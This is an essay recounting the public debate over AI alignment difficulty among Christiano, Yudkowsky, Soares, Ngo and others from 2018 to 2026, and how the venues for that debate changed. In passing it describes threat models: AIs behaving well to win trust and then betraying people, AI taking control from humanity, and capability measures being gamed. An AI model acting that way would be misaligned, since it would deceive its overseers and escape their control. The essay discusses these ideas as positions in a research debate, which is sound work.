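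Christiano was more specific about what might change his mind. He wanted to see whether AIs would behave well only to gain people's trust and then betray them, despite modest efforts to prevent it. He also wanted to know if AIs would learn things that simple overseers did not know and use that knowledge to produce bad outcomes. In 2019 there was little evidence on either question, so a faster debate might not have helped him much.

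Shah thought the common theme of the interview was that MIRI believed its arguments were very strong, while Christiano found them plausible but not strong evidence. In *AN #80*, an issue of his newsletter, Shah agreed with most of what Christiano had said. Christiano had argued that alignment was likely to be easy because well-defined problems about algorithms tend to be either solvable within about ten years or impossible. Shah disagreed, and thought alignment might take longer because nobody could yet state the problem without vague expressions such as "trying to do something".

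### The private conversations of late 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares, Shah and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, held another round of debate, much of it in private chat. They began publishing the transcripts that November. The series finished at the end of February 2022 with *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a thread where readers could question the participants.

In private chat they could reply to each other quickly, and everyone else could read the published transcripts, but readers could not correct a mistake while the conversation was still going on. Ngo also switched to a slower format. He had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's beliefs, so on 25 September he shared a Google Doc setting out his own. It came out later, with the participants' comments, as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Ngo began by observing that AIs had solved several of the field's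 great challenges, such as chess, while being far less general than people had thought they would need to be. If this pattern continues, AI may be able to do a lot of useful work before it becomes dangerous.

Yudkowsky struggled to explain to Ngo why he was so confident that this would not work. He thought that anything able to steer the world reliably towards a difficult outcome would be dangerous, and he compared hoping for an exception to hoping for a perpetual motion machine, which a physicist can reject without finding the faulty part. Ngo wanted to know which advance predictions Yudkowsky's theory had got right before he would trust it as much as thermodynamics.

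In a separate conversation about how suddenly AI would advance, Christiano's side had trouble explaining why it mattered that most innovations have little effect by themselves. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said this confused him. He imagined an algorithm that could do science as well as a person without vast computing power, and he did not see what the history of other inventions had to do with whether such an algorithm exists. Bensinger asked about this basic premise in the fourth published part of the discussion, after the participants had been talking for some time.

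Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to test their views on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold medal standard. Since Yudkowsky had considered this about twice as likely, someone who started out undecided between the two should now favour his view by about two to one. If no AI had succeeded, the same person would have favoured Christiano's view by only about 1.1 to 1. The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether people can align AI.

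### Two lists in June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why he expected AI to kill everyone. One reason was that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argued that people would not survive failure at the first really dangerous attempt. Christiano answered about two weeks later with a list of points where he agreed and disagreed.

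Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed since before 2015 that AI could take control away from humanity. Christiano's list made some of their remaining differences clearer, so critics could respond to what each man actually claimed. For example, Christiano agreed that people would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really mattered, but not that they could learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims.

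One researcher commented on the Alignment Forum that they would have agreed with almost everything in Christiano's list without knowing who had written it. Even after a decade of public argument, they were less sure about the parts that described how Yudkowsky reasoned, because they had engaged with him much less.

### What language models did to the argument

In a LessWrong discussion from about the same time, Christiano argued that recent AI was already evidence against some of Yudkowsky's older claims. In the 2018 challenge, Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to stay smart and good when many copies worked together. Christiano thought language models made this look much less difficult. He now thought it likely that imperfect imitations of people would do useful work and broadly share human common sense about what one ought to do, well before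 they became dangerous.

Soares defended Yudkowsky's view and said that it didn't look much worse to him yet. In one example, Yudkowsky had discussed two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroyed her music collection, and wondered whether an AI would know that the loss mattered. Soares conceded that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, understood enough to handle such a case, but he had taken the example to be about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want.

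Christiano complained that nothing seemed to count against Soares's view "until the end of days". He thought that if Soares expected powerful AIs to be unable to explain the consequences of their plans, every weaker AI that could do so should be at least some evidence against him. Soares accepted that he was losing a little credibility each day to people who had predicted steady progress. He thought the loss was small because he had never claimed to know how far language models would get before they stalled.

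Soares said he didn't expect language models to reach fully automatic programming. He would be surprised if tools like the programming assistant Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter by themselves. By late 2026, AI had come a long way towards that. It was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

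His doubts about AI's values did not depend on this prediction. He argued that a weak AI's good behaviour is little evidence of how a much stronger successor will behave, just as nobody could have predicted from watching chimpanzees raise their young that their human relatives would use contraception. Developers could therefore settle much of the argument about what language models can do and still disagree about whether the models are safe.

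Some of the old problems returned even though this discussion took place on a shared site. Soares apologised that his reply was short and unreflective because he was travelling. He said the two sides had looked for predictions they disagreed on, but had mostly ended up interpreting the same history differently. Another reader, who couldn't tell whom to believe, asked them to bet on something.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

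In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development. Christiano's objections had clearly not persuaded them of his more hopeful view.

One of the exchanges that followed returned to a question from 2018. Clara Collier reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, the magazine she edits, and objected that its argument relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares had not justified. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied on LessWrong within days that the argument did not need one. The speed of progress matters for Christiano's plan because gradual progress would give people more chances to use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one.

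Harms answered quickly even though he and Collier were writing on different sites, but they still disagreed about what the book's argument depended on.

### Other things that changed after 2018

The debate also grew as hundreds of researchers began writing for the Alignment Forum. With more people reading, someone was more likely to notice a bad argument or, as Bensinger and Zhu had tried to do, explain one side to the other. But participants had far more to read, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had no more time than before to answer everyone.

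In 2018, just as the new forum was starting, MIRI decided not to publish much of its new technical research. Shlegeris said in an EA Forum question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, that his technical work at MIRI was mostly on "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Christiano had complained that MIRI called his methods hopeless without demonstrating why. If MIRI's best reasons were in unpublished work, he could not have found them on any site.

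Language models probably made some disputes easier to settle. In 2016, Christiano and Yudkowsky had to imagine how an AI might predict a person's instructions. By 2022, Christiano and Soares could argue about systems that anyone could try. This new evidence would have helped settle some questions even if everyone had stayed on separate blogs. It also led to new disagreements, such as how much a model's polite answers reveal about its goals.

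These changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of the shared sites. Language models or the extra researchers may have caused any speedup in the debate after 2018, and MIRI's secrecy may have offset any benefit from the sites. A fairer test would compare two similar disputes over the same period, one on a shared site and one spread over several sites, but nobody has such a pair.

The disputes used here are also a poor sample. Yudkowsky and Christiano prepared the 2018 challenge before they posted it, AI Impacts recorded an interview, and the participants in the 2021 conversations mostly talked in private. Christiano also debated Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture privately in December 2022, on the workplace chat service Slack, and the transcript came out later. LessWrong gave these exchanges a large audience and a place for comments, but the main participants often answered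 each other elsewhere. People are also more likely to publish a conversation that went fairly well than one that broke down early.

The clearest successes in the comments do not show a difference between the two periods either. In early 2017, when the debate was still scattered, Dai and Christiano used the Agent Foundations Forum to restate a vague disagreement about the value of alignment research as probabilities. In 2018 a LessWrong reader and Christiano similarly narrowed a doubt about dividing up problems to a question of how much time each worker has. Both pairs succeeded after one person asked the other a definite question in a thread they were both reading.

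### Where the debate takes place in 2026

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are still the main public places for detailed argument about alignment research, but they have a lot of competition. Anthropic and OpenAI publish alignment research on their own websites, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers have a blog. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter that examines the safety reports for major new models. Many researchers also argue on X, formerly Twitter, where replies are fast but hard to find a year later.

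Someone following alignment in 2026 may therefore have as many sites to check as in 2016, but people often copy or link to important work on LessWrong, where others can discuss it. Mowshowitz, for example, crossposts his newsletter there. The number of sites now matters less than where the research happens. Much of it takes place inside companies, whose staff can discuss unpublished results with each other, while outsiders can respond only to what the companies release.

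A recent exchange between two of these companies was scattered and fast. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on his company's website four days later. He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to work together, but argued that the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

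Altman, Brockman and Kaplan could find each other's arguments without a shared forum, because journalists reported the proposal and Anthropic had a strong reason to respond to a rival's plan for limiting the whole industry. Dai had no such help in 2016, when he was trying to keep up with Christiano's essays and the notes Christiano later added to them.
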